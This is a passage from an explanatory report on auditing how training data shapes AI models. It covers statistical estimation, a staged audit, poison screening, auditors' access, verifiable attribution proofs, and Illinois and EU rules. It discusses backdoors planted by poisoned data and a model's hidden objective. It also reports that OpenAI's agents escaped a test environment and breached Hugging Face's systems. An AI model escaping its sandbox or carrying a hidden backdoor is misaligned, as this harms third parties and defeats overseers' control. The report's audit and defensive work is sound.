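Spending the whole retraining budget on flagged data would bias an audit's estimate of how accurate the prediction is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this bias with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Scans look abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Biopsies of 75 of those 100 find cancer in 50, while biopsies of only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans find cancer in 5.

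Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in every 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 such patients have it, and the scan caught about 57% of all cancers. The corrected figure is unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. If they had found one instead of five, it would be 87%.

The instability would be worse in the invented audit. Suppose the auditor tests all the flagged batches and 100 of the others. Most of the time, none of the 100 will be harmful, and the predictor will seem to miss nothing. If one is harmful, the auditor will estimate that 94 of the unflagged batches are harmful and that the predictor catches only about half of the harmful data. Even if none of the 100 is harmful, the auditor can only be 95% confident that no more than about 280 of the unflagged batches are.

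*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small tested sample with predictions for many untested cases. To estimate the share of harmful batches, the auditor starts with the share flagged, 5.85%, and subtracts the predictor's average error in a random tested sample. That error should be about 4.85 points, which gives an estimate of about 1%. The method produces valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the predictor's quality.

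In the invented example, the predictor is much better at finding harmful batches than at reducing the number of tests needed to count them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of tests by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between predictions and results. R² is 0.13 in the example, so the audit would need about 13% fewer tests.

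The rule assumes the auditor tests batches at random. Taking about 40% of the tests from the flagged batches, and weighting the results to correct for this, would save about 73%. But the auditor would need a rough idea of the answer beforehand to choose that split.

### A staged audit

An audit could use predictions in four stages:

1. Write down the edit, the behaviour, how to measure it and the threshold for a decision.
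2. Make the predictions, with a size and a range for each, and record them where nobody can change them later.
3. Retrain small models on a random sample of the edits, including some that the predictor considers harmless, and compare the results with the predictions.
4. Train the full model and test it directly, whatever the predictions were.

The first stage prevents the auditor from seeing the results and then choosing the measure or method that looks best. Goodfire's 84% fall in harmful answers, for example, was the best of four attempts.

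The third stage can take fairly little compute for fine-tuning data. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a study of preference labels, is a good example to follow. It describes training a 12-billion-parameter model with DPO and low-rank fine-tuning, using five random seeds. The control used the same preference pairs and seeds with an earlier version of the labels. The researchers point out that the spread between seeds does not include uncertainty about the choice of dataset, benchmark sampling or how well the result transfers to other models.

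Small runs are less reliable for pretraining. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate could change which of two datasets looked better. They recommend training the small model with a much lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 versions of a pretraining dataset, this raised the correlation between a 125-million-parameter model's rankings and those of a carefully tuned billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

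That result concerns general loss, not safety. The low learning rate works by suppressing the more complicated effects of training, which may include the interactions between examples that an auditor wants to detect. It would therefore be sensible to use an ordinary learning rate as well.

### Applying the stages to the three decisions

For data removal, the auditor should state how far the unwanted behaviour must fall and how much loss of other abilities is acceptable. The small runs should compare removing the flagged examples with removing the same number at random. Another run should train only on unrelated data, as Rosser and Lee did in their check. If that run suggests deletion will fail, the developer can try replacing the responses instead. The auditor can then test the prediction directly on the full retrained model.

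Poison screening is harder because the auditor may not know the behaviour or the trigger. In the first stage, the auditor can only specify the kinds of behaviour to look for and the number of batches to examine. Small runs can also give false reassurance. A random 1% of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain only two or three of them, probably too few to plant the backdoor. Cutting the dataset down also changes the mixture, and the poison's effect can depend on the clean data around it. Even the final tests may never include the trigger. Predictions are therefore useful for deciding which data to inspect first, but a lack of flags is a poor reason to approve a dataset from an untrusted source.

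An audit of category filtering needs two thresholds, a maximum for the dangerous ability and a minimum for related harmless ones. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the maximum should apply after a stated amount of fine-tuning. The auditor should train models of several sizes, since a filter's effect can grow with model size. The sample should include documents that the filter kept, to check whether a model could still learn the subject from them. Developers can rarely repeat a full pretraining run, so errors at this stage are hard to correct.

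### When retraining is affordable

If a developer can afford to retrain on the edited data, there is a strong case for doing that instead of relying on a prediction. The retrained model reflects interactions between examples, and the developer can test it for behaviours that nobody thought to predict.

Suppose testing one batch in the invented example takes 42 minutes on one GPU, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning job did, and a GPU costs $4 an hour. Testing the 585 flagged batches would cost about $1,600, and testing all 10,000 would cost $28,000. A large developer might well pay the difference. But even testing all 10,000 batches separately would miss any that are harmful only in combination.

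Predictions are more useful for pretraining and when there are many possible edits. Developers can't retrain on every combination of 10,000 batches, but they can use a predictor to choose which combinations to try. Some effects are so small that it would take many training runs to distinguish them from random variation. MAGIC can estimate these effects for one particular run.

### Who could carry out the audit?

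The developer's own staff are best placed to do all four stages, since outsiders rarely have the data, weights and training code.

Cheng and colleagues estimated in their 2024 report on the adoption of attribution that preparing influence functions for a frontier model would cost about as much as pretraining it and take far more storage than the model itself. They expected efficient and accurate tools for such models within two to five years, and thought cheaper versions were already plausible for fine-tuned models.

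Cheng and colleagues also expected AI companies to invest in attribution, because it could help reduce false claims and choose better data, but they expected companies to mostly keep it private. A company that published its training data could lose a competitive advantage, expose private information and be sued over how it collected the data. It could avoid some of these problems by allowing queries about only certain examples, or by naming sources without showing the text. Cheng and colleagues thought governments were highly unlikely to require public access to either the data or the attribution tools.

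A recent case supports their doubts about access. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

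Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more queries and computing power could make up for less access to a model's internals. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring bias in a classifier, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false output. None of their tasks involved predicting the effect of training data. They cite a more relevant exercise, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only ordinary query access did not.

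*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. Without that access, they can still learn a little about the training data. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) mentions statistical tests for whether a model trained on a particular dataset, and canary tokens, which let data owners detect unauthorized use. Both can provide evidence that a model used some data, but not of how the data changed the model.

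### Checking a developer's scores

An outside auditor might have the data but too little computing power to calculate attribution scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way to check scores supplied by a developer whom the auditor doesn't trust.

An auditor can retrain on some random subsets and measure the error of the developer's predictions, but an acceptable error doesn't show that the developer reported the scores honestly. Suppose a developer pays data suppliers in proportion to their scores. Halving every score would halve the bill, and the error might still be acceptable. A developer could similarly lower the score of a harmful source that it wanted to keep. The auditor therefore needs to know how close the scores come to the best possible ones.

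The proposed check works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses many random subsets of the data and a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns the models with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor repeats the marked runs and rejects everything if any model differs.
4. The auditor uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the developer's scores and the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. If the gap is larger than a chosen limit ε, the auditor rejects the scores.

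A developer who falsifies many of the models will probably fail the third step. Falsifying only a few can't change the estimates enough to hide bad scores. The auditor's number of training runs grows with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on dataset size, while the developer's grows at least as fast as 1/ε³.

The number of training runs required can still be large. Suppose outputs range from −1 to 1, and the auditor will accept predictions that typically differ from the best additive ones by 0.1. The limit ε applies to squared error, so it is 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the auditor then needs about 10,000 training runs and the developer about a million. This might be feasible for small classifiers, but not for large language models.

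The check also does not test whether additive scores predict well. If the examples interact strongly, even the best additive scores may predict badly, and the developer will still pass. The auditor must also have the training set and be able to reproduce the runs exactly.

It also doesn't prove that the developer used the declared data for the released model. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) address that problem by recording a fingerprint of the model at each training step and replaying randomly chosen steps. The resulting certificate can show that a run used or left out particular data. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Its practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program that runs alongside training.

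The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another approach, ZkAudit, in which a developer cryptographically commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on both. Such proofs are far more demanding for training than for running a finished model.

### What current rules require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

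Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", but can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit provisions don't mention training data or require evidence of its effects. If a developer's framework relied on data filtering to reduce a catastrophic risk, an auditor could reasonably ask how the developer knew that the filter worked. The auditor might never ask this if the framework didn't mention filtering.

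The European Union requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers use the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) to list the main public datasets and the most important websites, and to describe other sources. Enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

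The template doesn't require the exact mixture of data or any evidence of how it affects the model. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data would fall in the same range as a dataset a thousand times smaller. The section on removing data covers only illegal content, so a developer that removed lawful text because it made a model less honest would not have to report the removal there.
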